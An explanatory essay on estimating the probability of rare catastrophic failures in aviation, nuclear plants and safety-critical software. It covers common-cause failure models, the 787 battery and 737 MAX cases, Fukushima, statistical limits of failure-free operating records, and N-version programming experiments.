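The Fukushima flood disabled several backup power supplies at once. Any two parts that share a cause of failure can be lost together in the same way, and the simplest method of putting a number on this is the beta-factor model. Engineers estimate how often one channel fails, a channel being one of several duplicate sets of equipment that do the same job. They then estimate what fraction of those failures, β, would disable the other channels too. If each of two channels fails with probability Q, then

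P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic condition. If 1 percent of failures affect both channels, both fail about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the limit.

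| Share of failures that hit every channel | Two channels, losses per billion hours | Three channels, losses per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 percent | 10.1 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 100.1 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third channel makes system failure 100,000 times less likely if the channels fail independently, but it makes almost no difference if even one failure in a thousand is shared. Better parts also help less when failures are shared, because halving Q divides the probability of two independent failures by four but only halves the probability of a shared failure.

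For two such channels to meet the limit of one in a billion, no more than about one failure in 11,000 could be shared. A fleet of a thousand airliners that flew 75 million hours in its whole life would have only about 1,500 channel failures. Service records therefore can't show that the shared fraction is small enough, so the claim has to rest on the design.

Reactor analysts usually estimate β by pooling failure records from many plants, and values of a few percent are common. In the previous section's example, each diesel generator failed one time in 50 and both failed one time in 1,000, which corresponds to a β of about 3 percent. The model is crude for more than two channels, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. Contaminated fuel might stop all four generators, while a mechanic's mistake might stop only the two he worked on. More detailed models have separate fractions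 for losing two, three or four.

Aviation regulators treat linked failures as a single failure, which must not cause a catastrophe, so the manufacturer has to show that the channels are independent rather than supply a β. But no two systems on the same aircraft are perfectly independent, so somebody has to judge when the evidence of independence is good enough.

### How manufacturers look for shared causes

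The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense", and it describes three studies that manufacturers use to check for it.

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine the aircraft area by area. They look at what is installed close together, how installers might route and support the wiring, and what a mechanic could damage while working on something else. A leaking pipe, for example, might do no harm to its own system but drip onto another system's electronics. The analysis is good at finding problems between neighbouring equipment, but it can easily miss two computers at opposite ends of the aircraft that run the same faulty program. It also covers the aircraft as designed, and an airline may later move equipment.

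A particular risk analysis starts from events outside the systems, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning, a fire or a fragment from a rotating machine. Engineers trace everything each event could damage at once. The results depend on which events they list and how severe they assume each one to be. If they protect a cable against a small fire and a large one breaks out, the analysis will have been wrong even though it included fire.

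A common mode analysis checks the independence assumptions in a fault tree. For each set of failures assumed to be independent, engineers look for a mistake or condition that could cause all of them, such as a specification error, a bad manufacturing batch or the same maintenance slip on both sides. The analysis can reveal that the failures under an AND gate are not independent, but it is much less likely to reveal a failure that nobody put in the tree. It can also miss an error that the analysts share with the designers, such as relying on the same mistaken requirement.

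The FAA also lists possible sources of linked failures, including some safety features. A device that protects against overheating may disconnect more than one subsystem, and a sensor may feed the same bad reading to several systems. None of the three studies normally produces a probability. If they miss a link, the fault tree still multiplies the probabilities as if the failures were independent, and the final number looks just as precise.

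### A battery that was supposed to vent once in 10 million hours

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston. The battery that starts its auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, was on fire. Nine days later an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after the same model of battery failed in flight. In both batteries, cells had vented, which means pressure had burst discs in their cases and let out their contents.

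Boeing had predicted that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. According to NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the 787 fleet had two such events in less than 52,000 flight hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000. Japan's transport safety board, JTSB (2014), later counted three overheating events in less than 250,000 hours, which is still 120 times the predicted rate.

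The prediction came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the battery. It had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. GS Yuasa used statistical methods to estimate a failure rate from that record, assuming that conditions on an aircraft would be similar. The NTSB accepted that this is a normal method for parts that work under similar stresses, but found no documented comparison of the two uses. Industrial batteries don't change altitude several times a day, for example. The JTSB concluded that the calculation was "probably inappropriate".

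Besides this numerical error, the safety assessment contained a modelling error, the assumption that one failing cell could not set off its neighbours.

Boeing had classed venting with fire as catastrophic and venting with smoke alone as hazardous. Its analysis found only one cause of fire, overcharging, so the design included protection against it. Boeing expected an internal short circuit to ruin only one cell and release some smoke, which the ventilation could handle. In the Boston battery, a short circuit in one cell led all eight to overheat.

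The assumption rested mainly on one test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery. The neighbouring cells got hotter but did not vent. But the company used an early version of the battery and did not ground its case, which would be grounded on the aircraft. It also ran the test at about 10 to 15°C, the temperature of a typical flight, although the battery was supposed to work at up to 70°C. Nobody repeated the test to see whether the result was typical.

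After the fires, the NTSB and a testing laboratory repeated the 2006 test at 70°C, and every cell in the battery overheated. The JTSB ran three tests, and the overheating spread in the two with a grounded case, at 30°C and 70°C, but not in the ungrounded one at 30°C. So the 2006 result was probably genuine, but it applied to a battery configuration that would not be used in flight.

Either error alone would have been serious. If the predicted rate had been right but every venting cell had started a fire, fires would have occurred 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic conditions allows. If the cells had never affected each other, smoke events would still have been hundreds of times too frequent.

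Several layers of review missed both errors. Boeing said it had followed a draft of the FAA circular, which called for extra caution wherever a critical assumption could not be fully justified. The FAA had also issued special conditions for this battery in 2007, because its existing rules didn't cover lithium-ion technology well enough. One of them required the design to preclude "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". But Boeing's specification did not require the battery to withstand such an increase in one cell, so the certification tests did not include one.

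The FAA also never audited the battery maker before the fire, because it regarded the battery as part of a redundant system and therefore not critical. That is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors if the concern is losing the battery's power, but a spare battery does not prevent or contain a fire in the first one. The JTSB was also concerned that venting had probably caused a switch to disconnect the battery unexpectedly, and it wanted the risk of losing all electrical power reassessed.

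The NTSB could not establish what had caused the short circuit, because the heat had destroyed too much evidence. Boeing's redesign didn't depend on knowing the cause. Besides reducing the chance of a short circuit, it added insulation between the cells, a steel enclosure around the battery and a duct to carry smoke and heat out of the aircraft. The NTSB also recommended that manufacturers of future lithium-ion batteries deliberately force one cell to overheat and show that the installation contains the result. That is a much better test than checking whether a neighbouring cell survives.

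### The pilots as a backup system

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

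Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise and counteract the problem within a few seconds. This classification permitted one such activation per 100,000 hours instead of one per billion. It also made reliance on a single sensor acceptable under the numerical rules, because the ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions.

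That makes the classification depend heavily on how often pilots recover. Suppose a condition occurs once in 100,000 hours, the most the major class allows, and one crew in ten fails to recover. The result is a crash every million hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Even if only one crew in a thousand failed, crashes would be ten times too frequent. Crews would have to recover at least 9,999 times out of 10,000 to meet the limit, and nobody had evidence of a recovery rate close to that.

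The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of human error, so it allows manufacturers to treat a corrective action as successful if the crew would recognise the failure and the required actions would not overload them. In a calculation, this amounts to setting the crew's probability of failure to zero. The FAA's caution about inventing numbers for human error is understandable, but zero is the most optimistic estimate possible.

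The false sensor reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. American investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted activation had left out these other effects, so the pilots in the tests faced a much simpler problem than the pilots on the two flights. In beta-factor terms, the pilots were the second channel, and the sensor fault that disabled the first also made the second more likely to fail.

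Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, to activate only once for each event, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. The outcome now depends less on how quickly the crew reacts.

The FAA's current circular carries out Congress's 2020 instruction on documenting pilot response times. Where a design relies on a crew response, the FAA says the manufacturer should verify that the warning signs appear, that people recognise them, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. The manufacturer should consult pilots and human factors specialists, and may need to confirm complex cases in a simulator or in flight. It should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the necessary action is too difficult, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

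A documented assumption that the crew will respond within a few seconds may still be wrong, but a test pilot can check it with all the alarms sounding. The circular also says that manufacturers should not use crew action in place of appropriate system design. That instruction is probably more important, because it would still apply even if the measured response times were short enough.

### One flood and many generators

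The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from outside electricity, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami reached up to about 15 metres above sea level at the plant. The owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for about 6 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical switchgear and some of the batteries, and three reactor cores melted.

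Most of the plant's backup generators needed seawater for cooling, but a few used air. Two of the air-cooled ones stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but their different cooling and location did not help because the flood had ruined the switchgear that connected them to the reactors. Another air-cooled generator, at reactor 6, kept working and supplied enough power to save reactors 5 and 6.

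In the previous section's event tree, the analyst treated the loss of outside power and the loss of both generators as separate steps and multiplied their probabilities. At Fukushima the earthquake caused both losses, because it cut the outside power and set off the tsunami that destroyed the backup. The two sequences in that tree added up to about 1.85 cases of core damage per million years. If a flood that disables everything comes once in 1,000 years and always damages the core, it adds 1,000 cases per million years, and better generators would not reduce that figure.

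The plant's protection did not account for the flood, although TEPCO's own calculations in 2008 had shown that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible. The company put off acting on them. *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa et al., 2026) attributes the disaster fundamentally to a poor safety culture, in which people treated compliance with the rules as proof of safety. Japan had also been reluctant to make probabilistic risk assessment a full part of its regulations. Such an assessment might have helped, since it would have required an estimate of how often large tsunamis occur, but whoever made the estimate could have put the large wave aside as TEPCO did.

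The NRC responded by ordering American plants to prepare for disasters more severe than they were designed for. It required strategies for keeping fuel cooled, instruments to monitor spent fuel pools and, at some plants, stronger containment vents. Zheng and colleagues explain that the agency is not allowed to consider cost when a measure is necessary for adequate protection, and it put the cooling strategies in this category. For the vents, it had to show a substantial improvement in safety that justified the expense. The portable pumps and generators that plants bought are useful after many kinds of disaster, including some missing from every event tree, as long as the disaster doesn't reach where they are stored.

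Japan gave its new regulator the power to order existing plants to meet new standards or stop operating. The regulator used this power after geologists revised their estimate of an old eruption of Mount Daisen and it appeared that more volcanic ash could fall than the designs assumed. The European Union requires plant operators to reassess safety at least every ten years. In these reviews, France compares its older reactors with newer designs, and it has required large changes, including equipment to stabilise a molten core inside the containment. Regular reviews like these give people a reason to revisit the list of hazards used in a plant's original calculation.

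### What a stricter target could catch

A stricter target can compensate for errors in the numbers. If an estimated failure rate might be ten times too low, requiring a result ten times better than necessary covers the error. A margin only covers errors up to its own size, so covering the error in the 787's venting rate would have required a margin of several hundred times.

A stricter limit can also protect against an error in the model by luck. If the limit for smoke from the 787's battery had been one in a billion hours, GS Yuasa's industrial record could not have shown that the battery met it. Boeing might then have enclosed the battery from the start, which would have contained the fire that nobody expected. A stricter limit on major conditions might have forced Boeing to use both sensors on the 737 MAX, because a single sensor could hardly meet a limit of one in 10 million. But a stricter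 limit on catastrophic conditions alone would have changed nothing, because Boeing had not classified the failure as catastrophic.

At Fukushima, a lower target for core damage frequency would have helped little if the calculation still left out the flood. The cheapest way to meet it might have been to add another generator in the same basement, where it would have flooded too.

When Richard Meserve was the NRC's chairman, he described the temptation to tweak a model. A very strict target adds to that temptation, so it can also make the estimates worse. Zheng and colleagues call this the "curse of 10⁻⁶", after a core damage target of one in a million per reactor-year, and warn that owners may tweak their models without realising it. Zheng and colleagues are just as worried about a lenient target. Japanese owners report core damage frequencies between one in a million and one in 100,000, so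 the usual international figure of one in 10,000 would give them no reason to improve.

Some of the Japanese estimates for earthquakes and tsunamis are much lower, down to one in 10 billion per reactor-year. A figure this low isn't absurd in itself, since it can come from multiplying the frequency of a large wave by the chance that several defences fail. But suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model has missed something and the true frequency is one in 100,000. The average over the two possibilities is then about one in 10 million, a thousand times the calculated value. Almost all of that average comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so lowering the calculated value further would make no noticeable difference.

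Zheng and colleagues propose that each owner set targets below its plant's current estimate, with one upper limit on public risk for all plants. Every ten years the regulator would review the targets and require physical improvements to the plant. Requiring physical improvements is the most useful part, because an owner can lower its estimate just by changing its assumptions. The proposal would also need regulators who can check the models independently, and they acknowledge that Japan's regulator currently gives mostly general comments on the owners' assessments.

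## What accident counts and failure-free hours can prove

Plant owners and aircraft makers can lower a calculated risk by changing their assumptions, so accident counts, which don't depend on those assumptions, are an attractive check on the calculations. But accidents are so rare that most of the evidence consists of hours in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose that a failure occurs at a constant rate *r*. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−rT). An analyst can ask how high the rate could be before a clean run of that length would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5 percent or less, then at the borderline

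e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3

and the highest believable rate is about 3/T. Turned around, a claim that the rate is below *r*, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 3/r hours without a failure.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of a thousand airliners flying a total of 3 million hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. With no failures, accepting 50 percent confidence lowers the requirement to about 700 million hours, which would still take the fleet 230 years.

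The world's large Western-built jets have together flown fewer than 3 billion hours. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts their total since 1959 at 1,969 million, of which 78.3 million came in 2025. Even if all those jets had been the same design and none had ever suffered a particular failure, the record would only support a claim that the failure occurs at most 1.5 times per billion hours.

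| Claim, with 95 percent confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Fleet of 1,000 airliners | All large jets, at 2025 traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One major condition, below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks | 1.4 days |
| All system failures together, below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years | 5 months |
| One catastrophic condition, below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years | 38 years |

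So a successful type's service record can show, after about ten years with a thousand aircraft in service, that its systems as a whole meet the allowance British regulators started from, but it can never show that any single catastrophic condition meets its own limit.

Small fleets can't show even the first of these. Concorde had carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal accident when one crashed near Paris in July 2000. The type had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so its clean record had ruled out only rates above about one crash in 30,000 flights, which was already far worse than the rate for ordinary jets.

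### Starting from ignorance

The 95 percent confidence level means that the method, used many times, would be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that a particular aircraft meets its limit. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian inference, which starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what happens if the analyst starts with no idea of the rate. They treated every possible rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is then

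t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the future period is as long as the failure-free period already observed, the estimated probability of getting through it without failure is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the estimated chance of getting through the next 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of getting through the next 10,000 is only 9 percent. To estimate a 50 percent chance of a billion failure-free hours, the analyst would need to have already observed a billion.

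The starting assumption treats a rate between one and two failures per hour as just as likely as a rate below one per hour, which nobody believes about an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini concede that it is unrealistic, so they also tried starting from a definite belief. Suppose a system is required to have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for a thousand hours in testing without a failure. In one of their solutions, the analyst must have given the system a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test began, and the test raised that figure to 50 percent. In another, the starting figure is 49.9 percent.

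This result is more serious than the first because it doesn't assume the analyst starts out knowing nothing. Whatever the analyst believed beforehand, a short test adds almost no support to a claim about a very long period.

### What evidence from before the first flight adds

Before an airliner enters service, engineers have analysed its design, tested parts on the ground and flown earlier models. But this evidence is hard to turn into a full probability distribution over failure rates, and a distribution chosen for convenience can imply more confidence than the evidence justifies.

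Conservative Bayesian inference is a way around this. The analyst commits only to the few statements that the evidence supports and calculates the worst conclusion consistent with them. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) requires just one number, the analyst's initial confidence that the design contains no fault that could cause an accident. The method then assigns all the remaining probability to the most damaging failure rate, one low enough to have caused no accident so far but high enough to cause accidents later.

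The table gives the results for an analyst who wants 95 percent confidence that the next stretch of operation will be free of accidents.

| Starting confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Future operation covered, as a multiple of past clean operation |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 0.04 |
| 50 percent | 0.2 |
| 82 percent | 1 |
| 92 percent | 5 |
| 95 percent | 100 |

An analyst who began 92 percent sure can therefore make a prediction covering five times the length of the record. Above 92 percent, the table's predictions depend little on the clean record, because someone who was already 95 percent sure that the design had no fault was already 95 percent sure that it would never cause an accident.

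The method as described here suits design faults, which may be entirely absent. A hydraulic pump always has some failure rate. For such cases, the analyst can start from confidence in a low rate instead of in perfection. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, take a claim of one in a billion per flight and suppose that the analyst is 99 percent sure of it. If the claim is wrong, the true figure could be as bad as one in a thousand. The worst-case risk on the next flight is

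0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/100,000

which is 10,000 times the claimed value. As with the very low Japanese estimates for earthquakes and tsunamis, nearly all the risk lies in the 1 percent.

Failure-free flights reduce this number faster than the 3-billion-hour bound might suggest. High failure rates soon become implausible, because an aircraft that failed once in a thousand flights would have failed by now. By the same calculation, the worst-case risk falls to about 5 in a billion after a million flights and to 2 in a billion after 3.7 million. A thousand airliners making 2.5-hour flights would reach that total in about three years.

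Almost all of the difference between three years and a thousand comes from starting with 99 percent confidence. An analyst who started at 90 percent would need about 38 million flights, or just over 30 years. The starting confidence therefore needs justification, and Bishop and colleagues suggest that regulators study how often past safety claims have been wrong, and by how much.

Eight large jet types in Boeing's list have entered service since 2007. If each had about a hundred catastrophic conditions, regulators accepted roughly 800 claims about them. Two of those claims are known to have been badly wrong, one about the 787's battery and the other about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. This crude estimate of one wrong claim in 400 makes 99 percent confidence look reasonable for a single condition, but the errors affected two of the eight aircraft types. The estimate depends on a guess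 about the number of conditions and leaves out any mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

The calculation also assumes that flights are independent and that each has the same chance of failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work showing that small departures from this assumption can change the answer considerably. Airlines also modify their aircraft. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) argues that a fix can introduce a new fault of any size, so the cautious course is to treat repaired software as a new program and count only the failure-free hours since the repair.

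### Why regulators can start anyway

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that regulators can approve an aircraft even if the evidence available at certification can't support a claim about the whole life of the fleet. They need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Flight tests might supply a thousand flights, which is very few compared with the 62 million that the Airbus A320 family had made by 2014, but reasonable compared with what a small fleet flies in six months. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a longer period with more aircraft, and so on.

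This confidence lasts for less time when the fleet is growing. Bishop and colleagues show that if the manufacturer delivers aircraft at a steady rate, a failure-free record that supports confidence in five times as many future flights as past ones covers only about 1.45 times as many future years as past ones. Two years without failure would support confidence for nearly three more. A sudden increase in production shortens this period further.

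This is a quite convincing description of what regulators do. The argument works only if they stop when the record is no longer clean. After the first 737 MAX crash, airlines kept flying the type and taking deliveries for more than four months, until the second crash. The step-by-step argument had no support during those months, because it depended on a clean record.

### What the airline record shows

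Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents to large jets from 2016 to 2025. It attributes five of these to the failure of a system or component, including two that involved engines. The jets flew roughly 600 million hours in that decade (an estimate that allows for the pandemic years), so these failures caused about one fatal accident per 120 million hours.

Chance alone could easily have made the count two or ten instead of five. The usual way to account for this is a Poisson interval, the range of true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. The 95 percent interval runs from one accident in 370 million hours to one in 50 million. The British allowance for all system failures together was one in 10 million hours, so even the highest rate in the range is a fifth of that.

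Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) uses the same standard category, which includes maintenance problems and manufacturing faults, although the one-in-a-billion calculations mostly leave these out. The count also misses accidents that belong in it. Boeing puts the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash under system failure and the Indonesian one under loss of control, although the same software pushed both aircraft down. Both manufacturers also leave out the Air India 787 that lost thrust after take-off in June 2025, killing 260 people, until investigators settle the cause.

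Adding those two accidents would bring the count to seven, or one in 86 million hours, which is still far below the allowance. So the whole-aircraft claim holds up well for large jets as a group, and only a much larger error in categorizing the accidents would overturn it.

The same record shows that the original derivation is out of date. In the last decade there was one fatal accident from all causes in about 19 million hours, while the derivation assumed one per million. Systems accounted for 16 percent of these accidents, compared with the assumed 10 percent. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also reports an improvement, from one fatal accident in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. A new aircraft type that had one system-caused catastrophe per 10 million hours, the most it is allowed, would crash from system failures alone about twice as often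 as today's jets crash from all causes.

The record is much weaker evidence about a single failure condition. Five accidents in 600 million hours, spread over a hundred conditions, come to about one in 12 billion hours for each, comfortably inside the limit. But because that figure averages many aircraft types and conditions, one condition on one type can be thousands of times worse and barely change it. The 737 MAX had such a condition while the average looked acceptable.

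### Counting melted cores

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years, 2.5 times the NRC's goal of one per 10,000.

The answer depends on what counts as an accident. The three meltdowns at Fukushima can reasonably be called one accident, since a single flood led to all of them. On the other hand, fuel also partly melted in much smaller accidents at several early plants: Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland, and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France.

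| What is counted | Events | Reactor-years | Rate per million reactor-years | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine cores, including partial melting | 9 | 20,000 | 450 | 210 to 850 |
| Severely damaged cores | 5 | 20,000 | 250 | 80 to 580 |
| Severe accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 150 | 30 to 440 |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,000 | 100 | 12 to 360 |
| Three Mile Island, American reactors only | 1 | about 5,000 | 200 | 5 to 1,100 |

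Fukushima can reasonably be counted as one accident or, for estimating how many wrecked cores to expect, as three. But a Poisson interval assumes that events are independent, and those three core losses were not, so the interval for all five cores is narrower than it should be. The total of three accidents is therefore the better count for judging how much the record proves.

The choices move the central estimate by a factor of four or five, and the intervals overlap so much that the record can't settle most disagreements. It can settle some. Published calculations range from Rasmussen's one core melt in 20,000 years, through the NRC's recent figures of 93 to 150 per million for one American plant, to the 1 to 10 per million that Japanese owners report for their reactors. One can ask how likely three or more accidents would have been if each figure had been the true average for the world:

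- At 100 per million, the NRC's goal, the world would have expected two accidents, and three or more had a 32 percent chance.
- At 50 per million, Rasmussen's figure, the chance was 8 percent.
- At 10 per million, the top of the Japanese range, it was about one in 900.

After Fukushima, critics said that calculated risks were far too low. On this evidence, they have a good case against the claim that the world's reactors have averaged 10 per million or better, but not against the NRC's goal or its recent study.

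The standard reply is that the accident record of old designs doesn't predict that of new ones. This is plainly right for the Chernobyl reactor, a Soviet design that became unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building.

That reply is weaker for Fukushima, because the reactors there belonged to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom, one of the American plants in Rasmussen's study. Engineers have changed many plants since the accident, and those changes probably did reduce the risk. But every serious accident leads to changes, so the same reasoning could be used to exclude every accident, and the count of relevant accidents would always be close to zero.

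Littlewood's rule for repaired software treats the argument more fairly. If the changes after Fukushima made reactors different enough to discard the earlier accidents, the earlier accident-free years must be discarded too. That leaves about 6,000 reactor-years since 2011, all without core damage. By the 3/T rule, they show only that the rate is below one in 2,000 reactor-years. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 70 years for a world fleet of a little over 400 reactors.

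A truly new design has no operating record. If its maker claims a core damage frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, a hundred such reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without core damage to confirm it. Until then the claim rests on the probabilistic risk assessment, and anything the assessment left out could make the claim wrong.

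## Why software is given no failure probability

When assessing a new reactor, engineers can use failure rates for pumps and valves from older plants. Engineers seldom have such rates for safety-critical software, and they usually assign no probability to software failures in airliner fault trees.

Software does not wear out, but it fails whenever an input triggers a fault in it, as the altitude program in the first section did. In 2015 Boeing found that the units controlling the 787's four main generators contained a counter that would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, making each unit shut its generator down. All four units ran the same program, so if they had started together, the aircraft would have lost all four generators at once.

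That failure could not occur until an aircraft had been powered continuously for 248 days, at which point it was certain. Its frequency in service depended on how often airlines left an aircraft powered that long, and regulators ordered them not to.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), express this as a formula. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a fault, and the program receives *K* inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is

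P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the formula for a hardware part with a constant failure rate λ, with Kp in place of λ. A program therefore has a failure rate, but only for a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

The failure rate per input has to be extremely small. Suppose a flight-control program handles ten inputs a second and must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It must then fail on fewer than three inputs in a million billion.

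### Why testing and debugging take too long

That requirement, which Butler and Finelli use as their example, is ten times stricter per hour than the FAA's limit. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. One copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand would cut it to 114 years. Projects can rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would be weak evidence of the rate.

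Some programs can be tested faster than real time. If a system has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same demonstration takes 16 days. If it has to respond once an hour, the demonstration takes 32 years. Flight control needs ten or more responses a second, which leaves almost no idle time to skip.

Developers also fix a program when it fails, so each version should be better than the last. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and use it to estimate the failure rate of the latest version. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the remaining faults show up more and more rarely, and finding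 the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to first reveal the faults that cause frequent failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these makes almost no difference to the failure rate, and there may be many of them.

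### Three programs and a vote

The software equivalent of redundant hardware is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system uses the majority output. A three-version system fails only if at least two versions give wrong outputs for the same input.

Butler and Finelli consider a system whose versions each fail on one input in a million and run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. If nothing is known about independence, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

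Narrowing that range requires measuring how often two versions fail together. That rate has to be about as low as the target for the whole system, so measuring it takes as long as testing the system directly. A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Anyone who then concluded that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion hours, over 300 times too low.

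An experiment can therefore show that versions do not fail independently, if they fail often enough to observe, but it can't show that very reliable versions do fail independently. The best-known experiment on this question is reported in Knight and Leveson, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, different for each student so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully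 checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

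Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

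Teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the easy ones. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000. Two versions fail together on one in 100,000, a thousand times as often as the one in 100 million expected if their failures were independent.

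Knight and Leveson's subjects were students, and their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. But the subject with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as the others. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes to how the teams worked would do little to prevent correlated failures. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result came from a single problem, and that N-version programming might still be useful if analysts allowed for failures that coincide.

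Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents from five vendors in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The blog Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and found 424 to 426 in each, so programs in all three languages must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, although Knight and Leveson had attributed none of theirs to ambiguity.

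Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures. It is reasonable to write three versions for a threefold improvement, but that improvement cannot justify claiming a failure probability of one in a billion.

### Development assurance levels

Aviation regulators judge software by how carefully the manufacturer looked for mistakes, and don't ask for a failure rate. The FAA explains that engineers have traditionally found design errors through exhaustive testing or direct inspection, which still work for simple systems. Complex systems have too many possible states for these methods, so the manufacturer may use development assurance instead, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm.

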